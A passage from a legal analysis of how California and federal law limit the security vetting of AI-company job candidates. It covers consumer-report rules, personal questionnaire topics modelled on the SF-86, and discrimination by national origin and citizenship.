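According to FindLaw, ICRAA also gives candidates a wider right to a copy of their report than federal law, which requires the company to provide one only if it intends to act against the candidate. In California, the form must have a box that candidates can check to receive any report on them, even if they get the job. The company must then send the report within three business days of getting it.

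The state also regulates some of the vetting that employers do themselves. A company that looks up public records on a candidate must provide copies within seven days, unless the candidate has waived them by checking a box. If the company takes adverse action because of a record, it must provide a copy despite the waiver. FindLaw's text defines public records as only those of arrests, indictments, convictions, civil court actions, tax liens and outstanding judgments. The company's own investigators can therefore read a candidate's scientific papers, patents, social media posts and entries in a Chinese business register without having to provide copies.

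A breach of ICRAA costs more than a breach of the federal Act. According to the text on Justia, a person can recover their actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, but the $10,000 minimum does not apply in class actions. If 300 researchers sued separately and won, the company would owe at least $3 million.

### Investigating suspected misconduct

These duties make little sense when an employer suspects wrongdoing, because asking for consent would warn the suspect. In 1999 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which then interpreted the FCRA, nevertheless wrote in the Vail letter that outside firms' reports on harassment complaints were most likely investigative consumer reports. According to FindLaw's *Investigating Employee Wrongdoing and Workplace Misconduct*, employers then had to ask the accused employee's permission and later hand over the unedited report. SHRM, an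 association of human resources managers, describes employers' objection that this could expose victims and witnesses.

In 2003, Congress excluded some reports on workplace investigations from the definition of a consumer report. Under section 1681a(y), a report to an employer is excluded if it forms part of an investigation into suspected misconduct at work, or into compliance with the law or the employer's existing written policies. The employer may share the report with government agencies but not with other employers, so a lab that circulated one to its rivals would lose the exclusion. The exclusion also does not cover investigations of a person's creditworthiness, which makes it less useful in espionage cases, where debt is a common motive.

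An employer that takes adverse action because of such a report must afterwards give the person a summary of the report's nature and substance. The summary can leave out the sources of information gathered only for the report, which protects colleagues who talked to the investigators.

OpenAI could have used this exclusion after it found the recording device in its conference room. An outside firm could have interviewed the suspected engineer's colleagues without his knowledge or consent. If the company had then dismissed him because of what the firm found, it would have had to give him the summary.

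The federal exclusion's wording on written policies might also cover routine checks on staff who are not under suspicion. For example, a company could adopt a written rule that staff must report foreign contacts, then hire a firm to check every year whether they had all done so. Read literally, the exclusion covers these checks. A court might resist that reading, because it would let employers remove most checks on current staff from the Act just by writing a policy.

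In California, by contrast, ICRAA lifts its rules on disclosure, consent and copies only when the employer suspects the subject of wrongdoing or misconduct, so an annual check of all staff does not qualify. Even when the employer has such a suspicion, some duties after an adverse action still apply, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024). If the employer searches public records itself during such an investigation, it can withhold the copies until the investigation is finished.

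### A foreign-ties report from a private intelligence firm

Suppose a firm of former intelligence officers offers to check the three candidates for the research post. It would look for A's relatives in China, B's contacts with Saudi officials and C's past funding. All three have the same rights under the FCRA, which protects people regardless of citizenship.

If the firm sells such checks regularly, its work for the AI company is almost certainly a consumer report, even if it only lists a candidate's relatives abroad. The phrase "personal characteristics" in the definition is broad, and the company is buying the list to judge how far it can trust the candidate, though the firm might object that the list doesn't describe the candidate's character. The report is investigative under federal law if the firm also interviews former colleagues, and under California's ICRAA even if it doesn't.

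The Fair Credit Reporting Act would still apply to the report even if the firm called it an intelligence assessment or added a disclaimer. In 2012 the data company Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed personal profiles to recruiters without following the Act, although its website told customers not to use the profiles for hiring.

The federal definition covers only firms that do background checks regularly, so it may not cover a firm that does a single check as a favor to a client. California's definition has no such requirement.

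The company has more freedom to buy research on institutions than on individuals. A study of which Chinese laboratories work for the military is not about any individual, so the company can buy it and have its own staff compare it with candidates' résumés. Discrimination law governs whether it may then reject someone for ties to those laboratories.

### The proposal to override California's law

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies resist economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, 2026), submitted in April, he asked Congress to give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to check employees for "foreign ownership, control, or influence". Governments mostly use that phrase about companies, but when applied to a person it means roughly the same as foreign ties.

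His case against ICRAA takes up one paragraph, with four steps:

1. A counterintelligence assessment of a candidate is a report that ICRAA covers.
2. The candidate can therefore demand a copy.
3. Showing the candidate the assessment would defeat its purpose, so the law in effect prevents companies from making one.
4. Congress should therefore override ICRAA for these checks.

Whether ICRAA covers an assessment depends on who makes it. If a company's own staff assess a candidate, the company must give the candidate copies of court records and little else. Anthropic and OpenAI could use the former intelligence officials they have hired to make these assessments. A start-up with 40 employees probably can't afford such a team and would depend on an outside firm. ICRAA therefore makes confidential checks harder, especially for small companies, but still possible.

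Lyons is right about the copy when a California company buys routine screening. The exception for suspected misconduct doesn't apply, because having a cousin in Shenzhen is not misconduct. It would apply if the company had reason to think that a candidate was using a false identity or secretly working for a competitor, and those are the cases when secrecy matters most.

A larger gap in the proposal is that it leaves the FCRA in place. Even if Congress abolished ICRAA, a company that wanted to reject a candidate because of an outside firm's assessment would still have to give the candidate a copy first. It could withhold the assessment only from people it did not act against, and even they could request their file from the firm. To let companies withhold assessments from rejected candidates, Congress would also have to amend the FCRA, perhaps by giving companies an exception like the one federal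 agencies have.

Lyons writes that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate", but does not explain why. The best reason is that a real spy would learn from it which contacts the investigators had found and which they had missed, and the next applicant from the same intelligence service could prepare a better cover story. A detailed report might also reveal who had talked to the investigators.

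Much of this harm is avoidable because the candidate has a right to the report but not to the investigators' notes, so the firm can state its findings without describing its methods. ICRAA also lets the firm withhold sources it used only for the report when someone inspects its file. Federal agencies can likewise leave classified details out of their written reasons for refusing a clearance.

A candidate whom the firm has wrongly flagged may not find out without seeing the report. Names are an obvious source of error. The credit bureau TransUnion once sold an alert that compared only people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. In 2011, a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of this alert. The class in his lawsuit, which reached the Supreme Court as *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), included 8,185 people with such alerts in their files.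 Chinese names are especially easy to confuse in the Latin alphabet, where many different characters share one spelling. If a report confused A with a member of a talent program, A could clear up the mistake in minutes, but only after seeing the report.

Lyons's own testimony gives another reason to let people reply. He says researchers who join talent programs often do not know that the sponsoring organization works for the Chinese government, so a report might record the membership correctly and still give a false impression of the person.

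None of this means that ICRAA should stay exactly as it is. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in July 2026, suggests that Congress could override only certain procedural rules, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. A rule that let companies remove sources and methods from the candidate's copy of the report would address most of Lyons's concern while still letting the candidate correct a mistaken identity.

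The same article proposes that the government keep sensitive information to itself and tell a company only whether it recommends giving someone access. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 already lists personnel vetting among the ways agencies may help AI companies. An agency that gave such advice for free would probably not count as a consumer reporting agency. But if the agency gave no reasons, a wrongly flagged candidate would be worse off than someone refused a clearance. Both ideas were only proposals when the article appeared.

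### Continuous monitoring by a vendor

Some vendors offer companies a commercial version of the government's continuous vetting, which alerts the company when a court or other record on an employee changes. Each alert is a consumer report if the company uses it to decide whether to keep someone in a position.

Under federal law, one disclosure and one signature can cover later reports if the form makes this clear. ICRAA attaches its duties to each report, which suggests that the company needs a new disclosure and consent every time. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2019) dealt with consent for multiple reports, but the statute as FindLaw published it in January 2025 does not provide for a single consent. A careful employer in San Francisco would at least renew the forms regularly and send a copy of every alert to staff who had checked the box.

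ICRAA expressly covers reports on whether to retain employees, so a company would have a weak argument that the law does not protect current staff. The argument would rest on ICRAA's definition of a consumer as someone who "has made application" for employment purposes, but current employees all applied at some point.

Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.30*, the vendor must also re-verify adverse information before repeating it in a later report, unless it received the information in the past three months or has updated it from public records.

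The duty to provide a copy before adverse action is hard to meet in an emergency. Suppose the company receives an alert that police have arrested A for stealing chip designs from a previous employer. The company will want to cut off A's access to the model weights within minutes. It could suspend access while keeping A on full pay, send A the alert and argue that a short pause is not yet an adverse action, though a court might disagree. It could also hire investigators under the misconduct exclusion if it had grounds to suspect A of misconduct in the current job. The exclusion would cover their report but might not cover the original alert, which came from routine monitoring.

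### Automated candidate scores

It is less clear whether the FCRA covers software that ranks job candidates. The leading case is *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which two applicants filed in a California state court on January 20, 2026. Eightfold sells hiring software to customers including Microsoft and Chevron. The applicants allege that the company collects data from social media and other online sources (Bloomberg Government, *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants*, 2026). The software allegedly scores each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5 (Epstein Becker Green, *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*) and attaches labels such as "team player" or "introvert" (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026).

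The applicants argue that these profiles are consumer reports, and that they should have had notice and a chance to correct errors. Eightfold said that it does "not scrape social media and the like" (Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*). The case has moved to federal court, where Eightfold asked the judge in April to dismiss it. The company argues that making software employers use to analyze information supplied by candidates does not make it a consumer reporting agency (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). On October 1, Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) described the applicants' theory as still being tested and mentioned no ruling.

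The outcome may depend on where the data come from. If the software only sorts résumés the employer gives it, it resembles a spreadsheet, and Eightfold has a good argument. If Eightfold adds information about the applicants that it gathered elsewhere, it is doing much the same work as a traditional background firm, and the score is part of the result.

In a 2024 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now interprets the FCRA, took a view close to the applicants'. It advised that employers must follow the Act when they use dossiers or scores that outside companies compile about workers. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, FindLaw reports. The circular was only guidance, so withdrawing it did not change the statute, and the judge can still agree with the applicants.

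A frontier AI company could avoid this dispute by using its own model to score applications. The company would then be evaluating people for itself rather than supplying reports to others, so neither law's rules on outside reports would apply. But if the model also searched court records, the company would have to give candidates copies of those records under California's seven-day rule.

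## Personal questions about health, money, drugs, relatives and politics

A company can also question candidates directly. Suppose the AI company in San Francisco copies the SF-86, the government's security clearance questionnaire, and gives it to A, B and C with their job applications. Most of the form's 29 sections would cause little trouble, but some would put the company in breach of federal disability law and several California statutes. To comply, it would have to delete some questions and ask others only after making a job offer.

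The government is slowly replacing the SF-86 with a simpler Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), officials began the rollout in April 2026, collected just over 300 of the new forms by the end of June, and plan to use the questionnaire for all vetting by September 2027. In July, *SF-86 Section 18* (Jones, 2026) found that the 2016 edition of the SF-86 was still current.

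The company should give the same form to everyone who applies for the same job. The California Civil Rights Department's *Discrimination in Employment* (2024) gives the example of an employer that drug-tests only applicants of one race or ethnicity, which is illegal even though drug tests in general are not. Giving the long form only to applicants with Chinese names would be illegal for the same reason.

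Under the Office of Personnel Management's instructions for the SF-86, prosecutors may not use federal employees' truthful answers about drugs, misuse of computers or links to violent groups as evidence against them. A company can't promise its staff this protection, and a prosecutor could subpoena its forms. A written admission of drug use could also get C, who is on a temporary visa, into trouble with immigration officials.

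The table shows what the company may ask applicants for the research post.

| Part of the SF-86 | Before an offer | After an offer | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses, education, jobs and references | Yes | Yes | Few limits |
| Citizenship, foreign contacts and travel | Risky | Risky | Immigration and discrimination law |
| Spouse and relatives | Risky | Risky | Discrimination law |
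| Mental health | No | Only if related to the job | Disability law |
| Convictions | No | Yes | Fair Chance Act |
| Arrests without a conviction | No | Only if the case is pending | Labor Code section 432.7 |
| Cannabis use | No | No | Government Code section 12954 |
| Use of other illegal drugs | Yes, but not addiction | Addiction only if related to the job | Disability law |
| Treatment for alcohol problems | No | Only if related to the job | Disability law |
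| Debts | Yes | Yes | Labor Code section 1024.5, if the company wants a credit report |
| Misuse of computers | Yes, but not convictions | Yes | Fair Chance Act |
| Civil lawsuits | Yes | Yes | The company may not reject someone for having sued over discrimination |
| Terrorism and violent overthrow of the government | Yes | Yes | Labor Code sections 1101 and 1102 protect peaceful politics |

### Health and psychological tests

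Applicants for a security clearance no longer have to say whether they have had therapy, but they must report certain court orders, hospital stays and diagnoses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Anyone who reports one of these also signs the Office of Personnel Management's *Authorization for Release of Medical Information* (2016), which lets an investigator question their doctors or therapists.

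The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 sets different rules for private employers at three stages. Before making an offer, an employer may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination, but may ask whether the candidate can do the job. An AI company could ask a candidate, "Can you respond to security alerts at night?" but not "Do you take anything for anxiety?"

After making an offer, an employer may ask medical questions if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job and keeps the answers in separate, confidential files. Federal law doesn't require these questions to be relevant to the job, but California's Fair Employment and Housing Act does. If the employer withdraws an offer from someone with a disability because of the answers, its reason must be job-related and consistent with business necessity, and a diagnosis alone would rarely be enough.

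The offer also has to be real. In *Leonel v. American Airlines* (2005), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against an airline that had taken applicants' blood before finishing its background checks. The AI company should therefore leave the medical questions until last, after the criminal record check.

Once the person has started work, the employer needs a job-related reason for any medical question or examination, such as evidence that a condition is affecting the person's work. Sending the mental health section to all researchers every year would almost certainly fail this test. Employees can sue even if they have no disability. *Seventh Circuit Ruling Allows Non-Disabled Workers to Seek Backpay Under ADA* (Hanneman, 2025) describes the case of a jail officer whose employer made him take a mental health examination before he could return from leave.

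The company would gain little security from these questions. *SF-86 Section 21*, a guide on a jobs site for people with security clearances, reports only 178 denials and revocations on psychological grounds alone. Its percentages imply a total of more than seven million decisions.

A personality test can also be a medical examination. The leading case is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Three brothers worked for a chain of stores that required employees to take a set of tests for promotion. The tests included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which has scales for depression, paranoia and mania. Employees had to mark statements such as "I commonly hear voices without knowing where they are coming from" as true or false, and a high score could rule out a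 promotion.

The company said it was only measuring mood, such as the sadness people feel when their team loses the World Series. The judges questioned why a company would refuse to promote someone for having a bad day. They held that the MMPI was a medical examination because it was designed, at least in part, to reveal mental illness, and because using it would hurt the job prospects of people with mental illnesses. It didn't matter that no psychologist had interpreted the results.

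The court relied on guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The guidance lists seven factors for deciding whether a test is medical, including whether a health professional gives or interprets it and whether it takes place in a medical setting. One factor may be enough. Tests of honesty, preferences and habits are not medical.

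Other courts may be more lenient when the job is sensitive. MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008) contrasts *Karraker* with an Eighth Circuit ruling that let a Missouri city use the MMPI to screen police applicants. Neither ruling binds courts in California. An AI company could probably give candidates a written test of whether they follow security rules, but a commercial "insider risk" test that scores them for paranoia would be hard to defend if given before an offer.

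The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is stricter than the ADA. An employer may not request genetic information, including family medical history, at any stage, even for a good business reason. The SF-86 has no question about relatives' illnesses, but applicants must list 16 types of relative, living or dead, as Jones notes. An interviewer who went through A's list and asked how A's father died could violate the Act. If the company sends someone for a lawful medical examination, it must tell the doctor not to collect family medical history.

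### Criminal records

The SF-86's questions about crime mostly go back seven years, but applicants must report some charges from any time in their lives, even without a conviction, according to ClearanceJobs.

Under California's Fair Chance Act, an employer with five or more staff may not ask about convictions until it has made a conditional offer. It may then withdraw the offer over a conviction only after an individual assessment of how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves. If B had a conviction for drunk driving as a student, the company would struggle to connect it with access to model weights, but it could easily make that connection if B had been convicted three years ago of stealing a former employer's source code.

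The company must tell the candidate in writing which conviction is the problem and allow at least five business days for a reply. The candidate gets five more business days if they dispute the record and need time to find evidence. A San Francisco ordinance generally bars employers from considering convictions more than seven years old. It applies even if the candidate volunteers the information or a recruiter finds it online, whereas the state's seven-year limit covers only reports from outside firms.

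Employers mostly may not ask about arrests that did not lead to a conviction. *Let's talk politics* (Abraham and Jhaveri-Weeks, 2024) gives the example of an employee arrested at a protest. The rule has an exception for people awaiting trial, so a company could ask an applicant in the former OpenAI engineer's position about the pending charge.

### Debts and credit reports

California Labor Code section 1024.5 generally forbids employers to use credit reports in employment decisions. The ban has eight exceptions, one of which fits frontier AI companies well.

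According to the text on FindLaw, an employer may use a credit report for a position with access to confidential or proprietary information, including trade secrets. The information must have economic value because other people don't know it, and the employer must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. This clearly covers the weights of an unreleased model but not weights the company has published, though a researcher working on published weights may have access to other secrets.

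A recruiter who has no access to secrets would not fall under this exception, so the company cannot run credit checks on its whole staff. A separate exception covers managers. Seyfarth notes that the company must also tell the candidate which exception it is using.

Section 1024.5 restricts only the use of credit reports, so the company may still ask candidates directly about their debts. The government does this too, and has applicants disclose debts more than 120 days overdue, according to ClearanceJobs. But rejecting people for debt could lead to a discrimination claim if it excluded one group more often than others and the company could not justify it. Federal law forbids employers to fire someone solely because of a bankruptcy, though several appeals courts have held that employers may refuse to hire someone for that reason.

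A credit report is a weak way to find spies because it lists a person's debts and doesn't show secret payments to them. Aldrich Ames, the spy who passed two polygraphs, bought a house for $540,000 in cash, which left no debt to report.

### Drugs and alcohol

Cannabis use is the clearest example of something the government may ask about but a California company may not. Cannabis remains illegal under federal law, so applicants for a security clearance have to disclose using it. According to the California Civil Rights Department, an employer in the state with five or more staff may not ask applicants about past use or reject them for using cannabis away from work. The rule does not apply to jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance, but the research post requires neither.

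The ban also covers information the company finds on its own. If a recruiter sees a photo on social media of C smoking cannabis, the company cannot reject C for it, according to CalChamber's *Cannabis Use in California*. The company may still require all applicants to take a drug test. It generally cannot act on a result that shows only the inactive traces cannabis leaves in the body, but it may be able to act on one that detects THC, the substance that causes the high.

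The new federal questionnaire would be easier to adapt because it has a separate section on cannabis, which a company could remove. Federal News Network's *Goodbye SF-86* (2024) describes the change.

Employers have more freedom with other illegal drugs. The ADA does not protect people who currently use them, so the company may ask, "Have you used cocaine in the past year?" But it does protect people who have recovered from an addiction, so before an offer the company may not ask whether B has ever had treatment for drug use, or how much B used to take. It also may not ask the SF-86's questions about alcohol counseling at that stage, because alcoholism can be a disability.

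### Relatives and social media

No law flatly bans asking who a candidate's relatives are or where they live, but a candidate who answers and is then rejected can use the question as evidence of discrimination. Questions about a spouse or former partner carry a similar risk, because California forbids discrimination based on marital status.

Under Labor Code section 980, an employer may not ask an applicant for the username or password to a personal social media account, or ask them to open the account while an interviewer watches. The statute defines social media broadly enough to include emails and text messages. The company may read anything public online, but it may not require B to accept a recruiter as a friend so that it can read private posts.

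An exception covers investigations of an employee's suspected misconduct. After finding the recording device, OpenAI could have asked its engineer to show it relevant messages, but the exception would not have allowed it to inspect the private accounts of every employee with access to that floor.

### Politics and loyalty

The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, so in many states a company may reject candidates for their politics. California has forbidden this in various ways since 1915. Labor Code section 1101 bars employers from having policies that control, or tend to control, employees' political activities or affiliations. Section 1102 bars employers from influencing employees' political activity by threatening their jobs.

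In *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), the California Supreme Court held that political activity includes promoting a cause as well as a party. It also said the law protects applicants, since an employer could otherwise avoid firing Democrats by hiring only Republicans. In *Opinion No. 85-404* (1986), Van de Kamp and Kempsky, the state's attorney general and his chief assistant, concluded that the law also covers secret or suspected affiliations. They reasoned that a policy against suspected members would pressure everyone to declare their politics. Courts usually respect the attorney general's opinions but don't have to follow them.

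Whether an employer broke the law often depends on its motive. Abraham and Jhaveri-Weeks describe a talk show host whose employer fired him after he tweeted "ALL LIVES MATTER" in 2020. The judge let him sue because he alleged that the company objected to his view. A rule that applies regardless of viewpoint, such as one against missing work, is easier to defend.

These rules would mostly allow the last section of the SF-86, because it covers terrorism and the use of force rather than party membership or opinions. In *Lockheed Aircraft Corp. v. Superior Court* (1946), a case brought by 18 dismissed workers, the California Supreme Court said that the word "political" implies the "orderly conduct of government, not revolution", so section 1101 does not protect people who advocate overthrowing the government by force.

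An AI company might want to add its own questions, such as "Would you help an executive use our models to take power unlawfully?" This question asks about intended conduct that is a crime, so the company may put it to every candidate and reject anyone who says yes.

If a company asks candidates directly whether they would help with misconduct, someone willing to help would say no. The company would learn more from a concrete case: "A senior executive tells you to delete the logs of how he uses an unreleased model. What do you do?" A good answer shows that the candidate would refuse and knows whom to tell. The question should not name a real politician or party, because a candidate could then argue that the company was testing their politics.

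A question about membership is much riskier. Suppose the company asks whether candidates belong to a movement that opposes AI development, and A volunteers for a group that lobbies for a law to halt the training of more powerful models. Lobbying for a law is ordinary political activity, and a policy of rejecting the group's members would probably violate section 1101. Under the attorney general's reasoning, even asking the question might violate it, because candidates would feel pressure to leave the group or hide their membership.

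The company's best precedent is the California Supreme Court's *Black v. Cutter Laboratories* (1955). Cutter, a vaccine maker, dismissed Doris Walker, a clerk and union president who belonged to the Communist Party. Arbitrators found that the real reason was her union work, and that the company had known about her politics for two years. The court still refused, by four votes to three, to make Cutter take her back. It treated her party membership as a risk of sabotage, although nobody had accused her of tampering with anything.

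An AI company could argue that its models are as vulnerable to sabotage as vaccines. But the majority relied on findings by Congress and the state legislature that the Communist Party was a conspiracy under foreign control, and no legislature has made similar findings about groups that want to stop AI development. The case also concerned a union contract, and the court did not apply section 1101. In dissent, Justice Roger Traynor wrote that judges in private lawsuits were badly placed to decide which jobs Communists could hold. He pointed out that the government had not listed Cutter as a defense facility.

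An AI company with military contracts might use a narrower argument from *Lockheed*. The court also said that section 1101 did not stop a maker of vital war materials from dismissing someone whose loyalty to the United States it doubted. But a person can oppose AI development and be entirely loyal to the country. Requiring loyalty to the United States would also clearly disadvantage B and C, who are foreign citizens.

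Views are harder to classify than membership. The 1979 definition of political activity requires some action to win other people over, so a candidate who privately thinks AI is too dangerous to build might fall outside it. But the attorney general thought legislators were unlikely to have meant to protect open beliefs and not undeclared ones. The company may ask whether a candidate is willing to do the work, including training more powerful models, and may reject someone who isn't, but it should not ask what the candidate thinks the law on AI ought to be.

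The safest approach is to ask everyone about conduct that would be wrong whatever the motive: "Have you ever copied, deleted or altered an employer's files without permission?" If A had agreed to take part in a plan by A's group to damage data centers, the company could reject A for that agreement, but it would need evidence about A, not just about other members.

The company also has to be careful about treating a willingness to report lawbreaking as disloyalty. California protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to the authorities or to a manager who can deal with them. A candidate who says, "I would go to the government if I thought you were breaking the law," is describing something the company could not legally punish an employee for doing.

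## National origin, citizenship and immigration status

The SF-86 also asks where applicants were born and which citizenships they have held. A private employer that wants to act on the answers must distinguish three concepts. National origin is the country a person or their ancestors came from. Citizenship is legal membership of a country. Immigration status is the basis on which a non-citizen lives in the United States, such as a green card or an H-1B visa. US lawyers also use the term "citizenship status", which covers everyone from citizens to visa holders.

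A's national origin remains Chinese, although A is a US citizen with the same legal status as one born in the country. C is also of Chinese origin but is not a US citizen. B is not a citizen either, but B may stay in the country permanently, while C's right to stay depends on an employer. Different statutes prohibit discrimination on different grounds, so a hiring policy can comply with one and still violate another.

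### Title VII and national origin

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It applies to most private employers with at least 15 staff and covers hiring, pay and working conditions, as Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* explains. It protects non-citizens as well as citizens, but citizenship is not one of the listed grounds.

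The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co., Inc.* (1973). Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, applied to Farah in 1969 for a job as a seamstress. The company turned her down because it did not employ non-citizens. But more than 96% of its San Antonio staff were of Mexican ancestry, and the person it hired instead was a U.S. citizen with a Spanish surname.

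The Court ruled for Farah, 8–1. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that national origin means the country where a person was born or where their ancestors came from. He noted that the federal government had long refused to hire most non-citizens, and found it unlikely that Congress meant to forbid private employers from doing the same.

Justice William Douglas objected that people are foreign citizens only because they were born abroad, so a ban on hiring non-citizens in practice favors people born in America. The majority replied that Farah required citizenship of everyone, and that Congress, not Farah, had made citizenship harder to get for people born elsewhere.

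Under the ruling, Title VII still forbids a citizenship rule that has the "purpose or effect" of discriminating by national origin, and the regulation that J. J. Keller (2022) reproduces uses the same words. An employer also may not choose among non-citizens by national origin. The Court's example was a company that hires foreigners of Anglo-Saxon background but refuses those of Mexican ancestry. An AI company that employs Canadians and Germans on visas therefore can't reject C for being Chinese and defend the decision as a citizenship rule.

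Even if China steals more AI secrets than Canada does, that is a poor defense to a national-origin claim under Title VII. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer had made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistics but ruled against the employer, because Title VII protects individuals and many women do not outlive the average man. Likewise, the prevalence of Chinese espionage is little evidence that a particular employee will steal secrets.

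Title VII allows an employer to require a particular national origin when it is a genuine qualification for the job, but courts read that exception very narrowly. A separate national security clause depends on requirements the federal government imposes.

### Section 1324b and citizenship status

The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 covered part of what *Espinoza* had left out. The Act punished employers for hiring people without permission to work, which gave them a reason to avoid anyone who seemed foreign, so Congress included a ban on discrimination, now in 8 U.S.C. 1324b. Bloomberg Government's *Little-Known Part of Immigration and Nationality Act Packs a Punch* attributes the ban to concern for both American workers and immigrants with permission to work.

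The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* bars employers with four or more staff from discriminating against protected individuals because of their citizenship status when hiring, recruiting for a fee or dismissing. Protected individuals are U.S. citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum, but not people on temporary visas. The ban does not apply where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the employer to discriminate.

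The ban also covers a person's past status, according to the Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision*. For example, a company could not reject an applicant who is now a citizen for having first come to the United States on a student visa.

Permanent residents such as B lose their protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of first becoming eligible, which for most people is five years after getting a green card. If B got the card in March 2021, B became eligible in March 2026 and, without an application, would have lost protection that September. Someone who applies on time can still lose protection if they have not become a citizen within two years, unless they are still actively pursuing the application. Government processing time does not count toward the two years.

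An employer rarely knows any of this about a candidate, and asking could make a later rejection look like discrimination. Treating every permanent resident as protected is simpler. The other laws discussed here would protect B either way.

The statute's one real concession to employers is that a company may prefer a citizen over a non-citizen if the two are equally qualified. A, B and C are equally qualified, so section 1324b would let the company use citizenship as a tie-breaker and choose A. It would not let the company announce that only citizens may apply, because the company would not then have compared the candidates' qualifications. The concession applies only to claims under section 1324b, so B could still sue under another statute.

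Section 1324b does not cover promotions, pay or assignments. If the company hired B and later took away B's access to the model weights because B was not a citizen, B would need to challenge this under a different law, unless the change amounted to a dismissal.

Section 1324b also restricts how employers check documents. Every new employee in the United States must prove their identity and right to work for the federal Form I-9, and may choose which of the accepted documents to show. The employer may not demand more or different documents, or refuse ones that look genuine, in order to discriminate. If B offers a driver's license and an unrestricted Social Security card, the company may not insist on seeing the green card because B is Saudi. California's Labor Code has a similar rule that carries a penalty of up to $10,000 and does not require proof of a discriminatory motive. A security team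 that wants stronger proof of identity should run that check on everyone, separately from the I-9.

A rejected candidate has 180 days to file a charge with the Justice Department. If the department has not brought a case within 120 days, a candidate who alleges deliberate discrimination can bring their own case before an administrative law judge. The judge can order the company to hire the candidate and pay back wages. The statute sets fines for a first offense at $250 to $2,000 for each person affected, and Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and DOL Intensify Enforcement Against Tech Employers* (2026) notes that inflation adjustments have more than doubled them.

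### Section 1981 and the right to make contracts

A much older law, 42 U.S.C. 1981, gives rejected candidates a stronger legal claim, at least in California. It guarantees "all persons" in the United States the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". The first version, from 1866, protected only citizens and was meant to counter laws that oppressed freed slaves. Congress changed "citizens" to "all persons" in 1870 in response to California laws against Chinese immigrants.

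The statute applies to hiring because a job is a contract. Plaintiffs can sue an employer of any size without going to an agency first. Damages have no upper limit, whereas Title VII caps compensatory and punitive damages at $300,000 per person even for the largest companies.

Section 1981 forbids private employers to discriminate by race, including ancestry. In *Saint Francis College v. Al-Khazraji* (1987), the Supreme Court let a professor born in Iraq sue for discrimination against him as an Arab, but said that discrimination based only on his country of origin would not have been enough. An applicant of Chinese ancestry could therefore sue under Section 1981 over a policy against people of that ancestry, but a white American rejected for being born in Shanghai would have to use Title VII.

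Courts disagree about whether the statute also stops private employers from discriminating against non-citizens. In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987), a bank had refused a credit card to an Indian citizen who was a permanent resident. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the bank. It concluded that Congress in 1870 meant to protect immigrants from hostile state laws, not from private businesses.

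The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took the opposite view from *Bhandari* in *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998) and let a non-citizen sue over losing a job with a carpenters' union. Its reading is more convincing because Congress amended section 1981 in 1991, four years after *Bhandari*, to say that the law protects people against "nongovernmental discrimination". The Supreme Court agreed to hear *Anderson*, but the parties ended the case before it could rule.

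The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, has held that section 1981 protects non-citizens, but that case concerned a law of the Northern Mariana Islands, not a private employer. Judges in San Francisco have since let non-citizens sue private companies under section 1981, so B and C could probably use the statute against an AI company there.

In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held 2–1 that US citizens, as well as noncitizens, can sue under 42 U.S.C. § 1981 for citizenship discrimination in hiring. Purushothaman Rajaram, a naturalized citizen who works in information technology, applied to Meta several times between 2020 and 2022. He alleged that the company rejected him because it preferred H-1B visa holders, whom it could pay less.

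Meta argued that section 1981 raises everyone to the level of white citizens but does not stop an employer from treating some people better than that. Judge Eric Miller replied that "the same" right does not mean a right "at least as great as" that of citizens. He also relied on a 1976 decision in which the Supreme Court let white employees sue for race discrimination under the statute.

Judge Lawrence VanDyke dissented. He asked why Congress would mention white citizens if it wanted strict equality, instead of giving everybody the same rights. On his reading, citizens always have the rights of citizens, so they can never fall below the standard. He also noted that the 1976 decision rested mainly on what legislators had said about race, which has little to do with citizenship.

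The dissent's argument about the 1976 case has some merit, but the majority's reading is the law in California. That reading conflicts with *Chaiffetz v. Robertson Research Holding* (1986), in which the Fifth Circuit rejected a similar claim by an American employee of a British company. The same preference for citizens could therefore expose an AI company to a section 1981 claim in San Francisco but not in Austin.

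### California's Fair Employment and Housing Act

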